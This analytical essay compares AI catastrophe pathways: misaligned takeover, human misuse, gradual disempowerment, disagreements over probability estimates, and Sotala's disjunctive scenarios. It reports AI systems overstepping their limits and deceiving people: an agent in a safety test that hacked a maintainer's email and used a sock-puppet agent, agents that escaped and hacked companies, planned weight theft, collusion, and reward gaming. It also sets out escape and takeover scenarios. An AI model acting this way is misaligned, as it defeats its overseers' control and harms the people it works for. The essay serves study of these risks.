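Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how an AI would win. In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the book's website, they compare the contest to a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. An ordinary player cannot predict Stockfish's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish does, but can easily predict that Stockfish will win. In the book, they call predictions such as the route an AI would take "hard calls" and predictions such as the result "easy calls". If they are right, finding every takeover story far-fetched is not a reason to doubt that an AI would take over.

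The comparison assumes that the two sides start level. The blogger titotal raised this problem in a comment on Soares's 2022 post, complaining that the AI's victory was "not even stated as a premise", though the conclusion depends on it. titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, also tried the experiment with Stockfish itself. By the usual rating formula, titotal, a middling amateur, would win an even game about once in 1.3 million attempts. Removing some of Stockfish's pieces at the start changed that:

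| Missing from Stockfish's side | Amateur's material advantage | Amateur's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One rook | 14% | about 2% |
| Two bishops | 18% | about 50% |
| The queen | 30% | about 90% |

Stockfish played only four games without its bishops and ten without its queen, but its results fell too far for luck to explain. With a big enough head start, a weak player beats a vastly better one. People who caught a rogue AI early would have a similar head start, since they would control the armies, the power stations and the computers it runs on. titotal does not claim to know how large an advantage humanity would need, and grants that secrecy, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side.

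The book's reply is mainly about secrecy. In chess, both players know they are in a game, but in *Can we just pull the plug?*, also on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a smart AI would conceal its plans until people could no longer respond. They add that companies have seen AIs plan to steal their own weights (the numbers that make up a model) and have explained each incident away. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the 2022 post, answered titotal differently. He wrote that human brains did not evolve to do science, so a machine built for it should find much that people have missed. His example was AlphaGo Zero, which overtook some 2,500 years of human thinking about the board game Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself.

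Go has fixed rules, though, and a program can play millions of games without touching the physical world. Inventing a weapon usually takes experiments. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) doubts that even a superhuman AI could do this quickly, and argues more generally that intelligence is not the same as power. In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a fictional AI called Sable hides its thoughts from its developers, steals its own weights and starts a pandemic from a laboratory. Kraus thinks people could make the AI's task harder at each step, and that other AIs might help to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that those AIs could collude and leave humans out. Kraus replies that alignment may not have to be perfect to prevent that.

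The Stockfish argument shows that an outcome can be predictable even when the route to it is not. But whether AI takeover is predictable in this way depends on what the AI controls by the time people notice it, and the AI's skill alone does not determine that.

### Christiano's three-year warning

Paul Christiano also puts takeover first, with less certainty than Soares but on a much shorter timeline. He helped invent the standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, later led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he stresses that he speaks as a private citizen. In November 2026 he opened a lecture series in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By his definition, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), a takeover means that AI systems with their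 own goals control what happens on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks many people would probably die. If development continues as fast as possible, he puts the chance at "something like a coin flip".

A week later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them down. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Dividing the risk without precautions by that chance shows how little he trusts current methods. If only a superintelligence could take over that soon, he must think one built at full speed would do so well over 30% of the time.

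In Christiano's scenario, AI does more and more of the work of AI research, which increases the amount and quality of research labour and speeds up progress until developers lose control of what they are building. He doubts that they would notice trouble in time to slow down, and he thinks weak security would make slowing down risky, because an adversary could steal the models or methods and race ahead. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently gained enough access to both OpenAI and Anthropic to extract most of their work on algorithms. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which could take six to 12 months.

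Christiano argues that control would fail because training rewards an AI for high scores rather than real help, and AIs are learning to game the grading. His main example, which the journalist Shivaune Field recounts in *'Sock puppets'* (2026), comes from a safety test of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete a challenge, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the code's human maintainer got in the way, the agent covered its tracks, created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request, and hacked the maintainer's email. This is good evidence that an AI will work against people who obstruct it, even when nobody has told it to, but much weaker evidence that an AI could defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

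Researchers also disagree about the forecast of a rapid speed-up. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Christiano changed his own view partly because AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of results in mathematics in about a month. Those results are strong evidence about speed but provide little evidence about AI systems' goals. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) observes that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. Christiano now expects it sooner, but his reasons for fearing this pathway are mostly old ones.

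### People using AI against each other

ABC News reports that many AI researchers see the danger in people, nations or groups using AI to wipe out their adversaries, not in AI agents suddenly deciding to end humanity. This view needs fewer new assumptions than the case for takeover. The AI only has to follow the instructions of someone who wants to do harm, and such people have always existed. It doesn't have to develop its own goals, deceive its makers or outwit humanity.

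There is some direct evidence that people are trying to misuse AI. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to use its AI for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. One request was for help with a research proposal on mutations that would make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. Anthropic noted that such work could lead to better vaccines as well as a more dangerous pathogen. Misuse is hard to stop partly because a doctor and a terrorist can make the same request. Even the bioweapon scenario in RAND's extinction study has humans overseeing the attack.

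Some sceptics add that the takeover story is suspiciously convenient for AI companies. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risks, told reporters that such arguments are "sci-fi" and help the leading labs recruit. That may explain why a company would repeat the story, but not why Soares and Yudkowsky do, since they want the companies to stop developing advanced AI.

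Blocked requests are ambiguous evidence for ranking misuse first, because each one shows both that somebody tried to get past a safeguard and that the safeguard worked. They do not show how far the person would have got with an answer, or how many similar requests succeeded elsewhere. Making a virus more harmful is also far from causing a global catastrophe, and further still from causing extinction. A defender of the human-use view can accept all this and still reply that one company's filter does not protect anybody from another company's model, and that an attacker who fails can try again. The defender also claims only that misuse is the nearer danger, not that it is the most likely cause of extinction.

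*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reports that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, got onto the internet and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. No human attacker was behind this, so the human-use camp can no longer safely assume that AI does serious harm only when somebody wants it to. The camp can still answer that hacking a company is a long way from killing millions, and that people remain better placed to cause a war or a pandemic. That answer is reasonable for now, but AI could become as able as people to cause either one.

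The two camps' pathways also overlap. If a government stole a half-finished superintelligence and then lost control of it, which Christiano's argument about security allows for, both camps could count the result as an example of their own pathway.

### Gradual loss of influence

A takeover and an attack are both events, with a before and an after. Kulveit and colleagues, whose 2025 paper introduced the concept of gradual disempowerment, describe a catastrophe without one. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises the mechanisms they propose:

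- In the economy, AI replaces human workers and then the humans who make economic decisions, until people are irrelevant to production.
- In culture, a flood of AI-generated content changes which ideas spread, and some of it may manipulate people by exploiting their weaknesses.
- In politics, AI comes to run a state that is effective but gives citizens no real way to take part.

Ordinary incentives are enough to make institutions gradually stop serving human interests, without anyone planning it. Firms hand over decisions to AI to stay competitive, and a government that gets its revenue from automated firms rather than from its citizens' work has less reason to care what they want. Changes in one area lead to changes in others.

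Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) extend this idea in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that enough disruption can deprive humans of that ability without any AI gaining it. Suppose automated trading made food supplies too erratic for anyone to plan around. People would have lost control of their food supply, but Christiano's definition would not count this as a takeover because no AI would be in control.

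The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) contrasts decisive risks, which lead to catastrophe through an abrupt, dire event, with accumulative risks, which build up from many less severe harms. These harms wear down economic and political systems until the systems can no longer absorb a shock. Jedlička describes her main scenario, a "perfect storm" of manipulation, digital and biological threats, surveillance, falling trust, economic disruption and violations of rights, which slowly converge and then set off an irreversible collapse.

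Her account is often grouped with Kulveit and colleagues', but hers ends with society breaking down, while theirs may end with a society that works very well but doesn't serve people. Her account also includes threats that others would classify as misuse. An attack that a healthy society would survive could bring down a weakened one, so the same attack might count as evidence for either pathway.

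Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, published a critique of both accounts in August 2026. He credits them with taking society seriously but thinks they still treat technology as the driver of history and people as mostly passive. The feedback loops in both accounts all make matters worse. Neither account has people becoming alarmed, organising and pushing back, as they have often done in the past. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

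The social mechanisms that Jedlička finds missing include people's interpretations of what is happening. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its accounts were sound. People's responses to AI will also depend partly on what they expect from it. Some will form movements for or against it. Countries with different political systems will adopt it at different speeds, and early choices may lock some of them in. Individuals may grow attached to AI, or resist it because they feel pushed. Any of these could divert or reverse a trend. Jedlička thinks the worst disruption may come from the anticipation of very advanced AI, before the technology arrives, and calls this a "social singularity".

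The objection is a good one against any story in which society declines smoothly to its end, but a weaker one against the pathway itself. Jedlička claims that these accounts are unlikely to unfold exactly as written, which is true of nearly every detailed forecast, and he does not show that the resistance would be strong enough to win. The mechanisms Kulveit and colleagues describe suggest why it might not be. Strikes work because employers need workers, and citizens can put pressure on a state that depends on their taxes. If AI removes that dependence, people may object just as loudly but have much less effect. Kulveit and colleagues also did not treat the decline as inevitable. According to Chin and colleagues, they proposed measuring how much influence humans have lost and taking steps to strengthen human influence.

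So the dispute is mostly about timing, and whether people would organise while they still had the power to change anything. A slow process gives them more time but fewer shocks to organise around. Jedlička's alternative is not obviously safer. A society that fights over AI might avoid gradual disempowerment but end up in a violent conflict, which would shift the risk to another pathway without removing it.

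### What each camp would have to concede

If the camps disagree about the same event, rather than just having different thresholds or periods in mind, at least one of them has to give up a belief.

To rank misuse above takeover, someone who puts takeover first would have to accept one of two claims. The first is that weaker AI, in human hands, can do permanent damage to civilisation before any AI capable of a takeover exists. The second is that developers will learn to align powerful AI, but the people who control it will be less reasonable than Soares expects. To rank gradual disempowerment above takeover, they would have to accept that humans will hand power to AI before it is strong enough to seize it. Erdil's forecast leaves more time for that than Kokotajlo's does.

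The human-use camp would have to concede less to the takeover camp than a year ago, because AI agents have now hacked companies unprompted. It would still have to accept that such agents could become strong enough to beat organised human opposition, and that people would fail to catch them while people still had a large advantage. Ranking gradual disempowerment first requires accepting instead that a catastrophe can come from lawful and even popular uses of AI, with no attacker and possibly no deaths. That is partly a judgement about which losses count as catastrophic, so evidence about viruses or cyberattacks could not settle it.

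Those who expect a gradual loss would rank takeover higher only if they accepted that an AI could gain a decisive advantage while humans still ran the economy and the state. The gradual loss might be real but not have time to finish. To put misuse first, they would have to accept that one attack could do irreversible harm to a society whose institutions were still healthy.

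## The case against ranking pathways by probability

Soares, Christiano and the people who put other pathways first all rely on judgements about how likely something is. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton researchers who wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, think governments should not act on such judgements. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a probability is not authoritative by itself, and that nobody has produced an estimate of the probability of extinction from AI that could justify a law to someone who doubts it. They accept that a unique event can have a probability in principle, and they don't object to forecasting as an academic exercise or to companies using forecasts for private decisions.

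### Three ways to justify a number

A forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can point to similar past events (induction), reason from a theory (deduction), or ask the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for forecasts of AI extinction.

Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident by induction from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Choosing the class always takes judgement, but for car accidents a different choice might change the answer by only 20% or so. The choice is harder for political events. For example, someone forecasting in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro could have used failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced currency changes as the reference class. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and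 accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about the main unknowns, which are whether anyone can build a superintelligence and whether people would lose control of it.

Even thousands of past cases can be too few to give a reliable probability of extinction. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal uses the example of terrorism. Researchers compiled the death tolls of more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that larger attacks become rarer at a steady rate. titotal extended this pattern to the whole human population and got a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years, but advised readers not to take the figure very seriously. The pattern holds for death tolls across about three orders of magnitude, and the calculation extends it across seven more. A very slight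 departure from the pattern could make the answer a thousand times smaller.

Theory can fill such a gap when the system is physical. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate the frequency of impacts far larger than any they have seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers estimate what human-level AI will require by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this approach much less reliable than the asteroid model. It also has no bearing on whether people would stay in control.

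The remaining basis for a probability is personal judgement. The middle half of the AI experts in the Persuasion Tournament gave estimates from 0.25% to 12%, and the estimates of at least a quarter of the superforecasters were indistinguishable from zero on the published graph. Narayanan and Kapoor found few quantitative models among the reasons forecasters gave. One reason was that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster, and accidentally wipe out humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they think it doesn't make a forecaster's hunch better than anyone else's.

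The format of a question can matter more than who answers it. titotal describes a 2023 survey in which 912 college graduates gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a median chance of 2%. In a follow-up, the researchers first gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. Whatever the true figure, at least one of those medians is wrong by a factor of more than 700. Experts may be harder to sway than the public, but they also mostly answer in percentages.

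### Two forecasters, one with a floor of 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that forecasting skill carries over from one subject to another, so a good track record on other subjects may not justify an estimate that the forecaster can't explain. Few people would believe an excellent election forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year.

They also argue that errors about rare events barely affect a forecaster's track record. In their thought experiment, two forecasters, F and G, each predict a different set of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that. F is the better forecaster, but it would take a very long time to learn this from their track records.

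The logarithmic score shows why. It is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and worse ones score below that. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.1%, and F says 0.1% while G says 1%. If the event doesn't happen, which is almost certain, G scores about 0.009 less than F. When a forecaster says 70% on an ordinary question, the score is 0.85 higher if the event happens than if it doesn't, so one unlucky outcome for F can offset G's lower scores on more than 90 rare events.

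Rare events are also a small part of the record. G departs from the truth on only 1% of questions, so its average score is about 0.000025 worse than F's. Luck moves the score on a single question by roughly 0.3, and the average over N questions by 0.3/√N. It takes about 160 million questions for the effect of luck to shrink to the size of the gap. With the Brier score, which squares the distance between the forecast and the outcome, the gap is even smaller, and it takes around a trillion questions. For a floor of ε, the number of forecasts needed grows with 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score.

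Narayanan and Kapoor overstate their case when they conclude that nobody could detect such overestimation from a track record. The number of questions needed is so large partly because F and G answer different ones. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 would usually be enough. A test using only remote events would need fewer. If someone gave each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance and was right each time, there would be only a 5% chance that none of them happened.

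Testing how well forecasters judge small probabilities would take hundreds of unlikely events that resolve soon. A forecaster who did well on earthquakes and bank failures might still know nothing about superintelligence. This doubt about whether skill carries over is a better objection than the number of events needed.

### Reasons to suspect that the estimates are too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the errors are mostly overestimates. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that belief can reasonably lead them to fear it too. In the AI safety community, a high "p(doom)", one's estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster, has become a way to show commitment. Many forecasters belong to circles that already worry about existential risk, so they are not a neutral check. People who give estimates later may also shift their answers towards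 published medians.

Scoring could also push estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report a high number. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance is somewhere between 1 in a million and 10%, with every tenfold step in that range equally likely. The median is about 0.03%, but the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the average, which is about 0.9%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median may be closer to what we mean by a person's true belief. For a decision, though, the average is usually the right figure, because a real possibility of a 10% risk should count for more than a real possibility of a negligible one. Scoring is therefore a weaker reason than social pressure to suspect the estimates.

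titotal adds a mistake that feels like modesty. Someone who knows little about volcanoes might put the chance of a giant Yellowstone eruption in the next 50 years at 5%, so as not to sound overconfident, when the scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

Estimates can also be too low. In 2015 the election analyst Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of several stages. He probably underestimated how much success at one stage would help at the next. People also tend to expect the future to resemble the present. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters may underestimate the risk from AI, but they find the reasons for this less persuasive. They leave those reasons out because, they argue, the people calling for restrictions on AI rely on high estimates and should have to defend them.

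### What a government owes the people it restricts

This last step is more political than statistical. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stops companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, it owes an explanation to everyone who would have benefited. It can't provide one by citing a median expert estimate of 3% unless the experts can explain that estimate.

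They also worry about how officials use the numbers. If a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people counts as 80 million expected deaths, almost any restriction seems justified. If extinction counts as an infinite loss because it prevents all future lives, no probability is small enough to ignore. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's argument for believing in God.

Other people may not understand a probability the way its author meant it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while hardly anyone would accept a 10% risk from a plane or a drug. Lina Khan, while chairing the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

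The principle about freedom gives no reason to think the risk is low. It also applies less to a foundation choosing between research on bioweapons and research on misaligned AI, since neither grant restricts anybody.

### Resilience as the alternative

Narayanan and Kapoor propose an alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They expect AI to spread through society at the speed of earlier technologies, with people still in control. They don't expect everyone to agree, so they look for policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Their central proposal is resilience, which means preparing society to keep working through a shock.

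Three of their four groups of policies should help no matter what AI turns out to be. One protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press. Another builds the capacity to respond, for example through research funding, transparency rules and technical experts in government. The third consists of direct safeguards, including early-warning systems, compulsory incident reports and legal protection for whistleblowers.

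The remaining group includes promoting open models and competition between developers. These policies would spread defensive tools and prevent a few companies from gaining too much power, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing them cautiously for now and being ready to change course. They reject nonproliferation, which uses licences, export controls or bans on open models to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They think it would become harder to enforce as costs fall, and that a flaw in one of the few permitted models could affect everyone who relied on it.

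Unlike their case for the first three groups, their advice on open models needs an estimate of the risk. They say it would backfire if a superintelligence arrived, so anyone who follows it is betting that one won't arrive before the policy can be reversed. This part of their programme therefore contains a prediction, although they later warned against "the false comfort of prediction" in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

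### What they have said in 2026

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July conference talk, defended the normal-technology view "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. After the hacking by OpenAI's agents became public, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model. They also admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. In 2025 they had written that automated bug-finding tends to favour defenders. They now find it plausible that AI will shift the advantage to attackers, and they want urgent action.

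They also claim some support from the incidents. The agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from able to do serious harm, as one would expect if danger grows gradually. They think extra money would do more good spent on control (limiting and monitoring what an AI can do) than on alignment (giving it the right goals), and they want separate defences against specific dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI. They still offer no probability of doom. The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) noted that they did not directly address the estimate by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger of a more than 10% chance of extinction within ten years.

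Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. In November they helped found a research organisation, STABL. They also plan to look for a discontinuity that would undermine their framework, by measuring how close AI is to improving itself.

### Replies in defence of probabilities

Professional forecasters reply that everybody makes predictions about AI, and that stating them as numbers only makes them clearer. "Unlikely" might mean 20% to one reader and 0.1% to another. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves use a number where an adjective would have been less clear. To explain why Khan's 15% was not optimistic, they say it is about a thousand times higher than a figure they would accept as techno-optimist, which would be roughly 0.015%.

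Putting numbers on forecasts can also help identify what people disagree about. Suppose a sceptic gives AI extinction a 0.01% chance and a worried colleague gives it 10%. Then an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down a national power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had thought such an attack very unlikely, moves up to 0.5%, while the colleague, who had expected one, moves only to 10.2%. If both had written down their forecasts of such an attack beforehand, an observer could see whose forecast was more accurate, even though the question of extinction remained open.

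Changes in a forecast can be useful when commentators contradict one another. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before it happened. Narayanan and Kapoor would not object to that example, since wars have precedents and the answer came quickly. They would like similar forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, but they warn that a question precise enough to settle may no longer measure anything important. For example, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined this as doing well in graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it had little relevance to policy.

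The most damaging reply is that ignorance undermines low estimates as much as high ones. If nobody can say whether the risk is 0.01% or 10%, treating it as 0.01% is unjustified. Narayanan and Kapoor nonetheless wrote in 2024 that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. They have arguments for this claim, but it also lacks a reference class, tested theory or track record. They also asked for policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. A consistent test would also require those policies to be adequate if the risk is high.

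### Whether a ranking survives

Narayanan and Kapoor were attacking estimates of the total risk. A ranking is less demanding in one respect, because it needs only the ratios between pathways. Takeover by one AI and takeover by many both require that somebody builds highly capable AI. Call the chance of that C, and let a and b be the chances of the two takeovers once it has happened. Then C drops out of the comparison:

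(C × a) / (C × b) = a / b

As with conditional probabilities, people can agree on the order of the pathways while disagreeing about the total risk. Exaggerating every risk tenfold would not change the order either.

If three pathways have true chances of 0.5%, 0.02% and 0.0001%, G reports 1% for each, so their order is lost. People who answer in percentages and feel it would be arrogant to go below 1% may produce the same false tie.

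Ranking pathways also requires more than estimating the total probability of catastrophe. Someone can believe that AI will probably end in disaster without having any idea how, as in the comparison with Stockfish. To rank the pathways, that person would first have to decide where one ends and another begins, and set a common threshold and period. The errors in the separate estimates would also have to be small compared with the gaps between pathways. Suppose each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, independently of the others. If one pathway is really three times as likely as another, the estimates will put them in the wrong order about 37% of the time. If it is a hundred times as likely, that falls to 8%. Very poor estimates can therefore be good enough to rank pathways whose probabilities are far apart, but not the close ones that experts tend to disagree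 about.

The errors are also unlikely to be the same size for every pathway. Past attacks and wars give analysts some basis for estimating the probability of misuse that kills thousands of people, though titotal's terrorism example suggests that this record covers only events far smaller than extinction. Misaligned takeover has no precedent, so ranking it against misuse means comparing an estimate based on some data with one based on almost none.

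C does not cancel between those two pathways either. Suppose misuse has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence, while takeover has a 20% chance if someone does and no chance otherwise. Someone who gives superintelligence a 5% chance puts takeover at 1% and ranks misuse first, while someone who gives it a 50% chance puts takeover at 10% and ranks takeover first. They disagree only about how likely superintelligence is, which is one of the unknowns that Narayanan and Kapoor say no reference class can settle.

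Narayanan and Kapoor also rank risks, but without numbers. In *AI as Normal Technology* they call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They add that if AI is normal technology, inequality, mass surveillance and the erosion of democracy become far more important than the catastrophic risks. An official could explain these reasons to the public, whereas most survey medians come with no such reasons. But the second judgement holds only if AI is normal technology. A government choosing between their list and Soares's needs some view of how likely that is, unless it can find measures that work well under both.

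## The case for analysing many risk sources together

Some researchers map everything that could cause a catastrophe before ranking the causes, or without ranking them at all. They look for connections between the causes and ask what could interrupt each one. They have several separate reasons for working this way, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

### Sotala's five choices

Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, observed that most discussion of the dangers of AGI followed one story. A research group builds an AGI, which becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Sotala thinks this could happen, but that concentrating on it makes people miss other routes to disaster. It also invites the fair criticism that the story depends on a lot of specific details. So he split the story into five parts and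 asked what else each part could be:

- The AI's advantage could be decisive, which means enough to dominate the world completely, or only major, which means enough to cause a global catastrophe with ten million or more deaths.
- The AI could wait until it is very capable before it turns against people, or it could act early.
- Its abilities could come from an intelligence explosion, in which it repeatedly improves itself. They could also come from a few "crucial capabilities", such as manipulation, hacking or biological warfare, or from people gradually handing over power.
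- It could escape, or its owners could release it. They might want profit, have criminal aims, think that freedom is its right, trust it too much or be close to death and desperate. It could also stay confined but be in control in practice, because nobody dares to ignore its advice.
- There could be one AI or many.

The full chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019), adds further sources of ability, including a "hardware overhang", where the computers needed to run a powerful AI are already in place when someone works out the software. Sotala combines the choices into four example scenarios:

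| Scenario | Advantage | When the AI turns | Source of ability | Route to freedom | Number of AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classic takeover | Decisive | Late | Intelligence explosion | Escape | One |
| The gradual takeover | Major | Late | Gradual shift in power | Release for profit | Many |
| The wars of the desperate AIs | Major | Early | Crucial capabilities | Escape | Many |
| Is humanity feeling lucky? | Decisive | Late | Crucial capabilities | Confined but in control | One |

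The options in this table alone allow 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations, though some make little sense.

In the "wars of the desperate AIs" scenario, many organisations build AIs that don't share human values and are not yet very powerful. Each AI would have a better chance of success if it waited and prepared, but a rival might move first. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of success if it attacks today. After a year of preparation it would have a 60% chance, but there is a 95% chance that a rival ruins its plans before then. Waiting gives it only a 3% chance overall (0.60 × 0.05), so it attacks today and almost certainly fails. Humans eventually defeat the AIs, but several such attacks kill millions of people first.

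In "Is humanity feeling lucky?", Google uses an AI as a strategic adviser, and its advice makes the company more powerful. By the time the AI nudges the company towards increasingly questionable actions, nobody outside is strong enough to object. The AI also writes code that people find hard to understand, and this code secretly sabotages other AI projects until Google is the dominant world power. Better containment would not help, because the AI never escapes and the company's own staff carry out the plan. An outside observer would probably call this a concentration of power and might not notice that it was also an AI takeover.

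### What a single story leaves out

Security engineers study a system by asking how a determined attacker could break it. An analyst who considers only one attack will defend against only that one. In *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*, a Polish translation of the chapter, Sotala (2024) wants people who work on AI safety to think like security engineers, because a plausible plan for getting something right does not make it safe.

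Some evidence suggests that people who write about AI risk do have narrow lists in mind. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) sorted 1,725 entries from 74 published classifications into 24 subdomains. The Delphi study later used these subdomains as its list of risks, and MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines them for the public. The classifications covered an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. Only 7% included risks from many AIs interacting, which is the setting of two of Sotala's four scenarios.

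Slattery and colleagues also found that 62% of the entries they could classify described dangers that arise after a company releases a system, while 13% described earlier dangers. The rest covered both periods or did not specify one. After OpenAI's agents escaped in 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that they too had neglected the danger from models still in development. One incident can't show how large that danger is, but it does show that a danger can be real even if few people have listed it.

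The 2020 survey of safety researchers also supports analysing many risk sources together, because "other" ranked as the most likely pathway. Psychologists have found in experiments that people give too little weight to possibilities a list omits.

Critch and Russell tried to leave nothing out. In *TASRA* (2023), they borrow the logic of a fault tree, in which the branches at each fork cover every possibility, and sort harms to society by who is responsible. If no single institution is mainly responsible, the harm belongs to a type they call diffusion of responsibility. Otherwise its type depends on what the technology's creators expected and wanted:

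- The effect on society was much bigger than they expected.
- They expected a big effect, but it was worse than they expected.
- They did not care about the harm, which was a side effect of something else they wanted.
- Criminals used the technology as a weapon.
- A state used it as a weapon.

The diffusion branch covers cases that a search for a culprit would miss. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped about a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage. Critch and Russell imagine a slower and much worse version, the "production web", which no single company causes or could prevent by behaving better. Companies buy AI tools that advise managers and later replace them. Automated firms outcompete the rest, and at first nearly everyone benefits from cheaper goods. Eventually the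 firms that handle materials, construction, freight and manufacturing trade mostly with one another and need nothing from people. By the time people realise that these firms are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, society depends on the firms too much to shut them down easily.

A classification can cover every risk and still be useless. Critch and Russell give the example of dividing risks into those that occur on prime-numbered days of the month and those that don't. They think a classification is worth having only if it reveals new risks or suggests useful measures. The production web is a reasonable example of a newly revealed risk, since most earlier technical papers on extinction had dealt with a single misaligned system.

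### How far a refutation reaches

Proof that a competent company can keep any AI confined would rule out escapes from competent companies, but not scenarios in which the owners release the AI or obey it. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) described four ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage and noted that they don't exclude one another. For example, an AI that had slowly gained power through the economy could later find a way to become far more powerful.

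Refuting an assumption that many scenarios share weakens all of them at once. All four of Sotala's examples involve AIs that come to act against human interests. If the machine-learning researchers who see AI as a controllable tool could show that it will never have goals of its own, they would undermine all four, though they would still have to address misuse and war. Critics should therefore look for shared assumptions, and people who argue that the risk is real should say which scenarios would remain plausible if each assumption were false.

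Bales (2025), an Oxford philosopher, says that his account of one threat and Kasirzadeh's account of a related one use different framings and evidence, and that this strengthens the case for taking the whole family of threats seriously. An error in one account need not undermine the other, whereas a second account that relied on the same evidence would add little.

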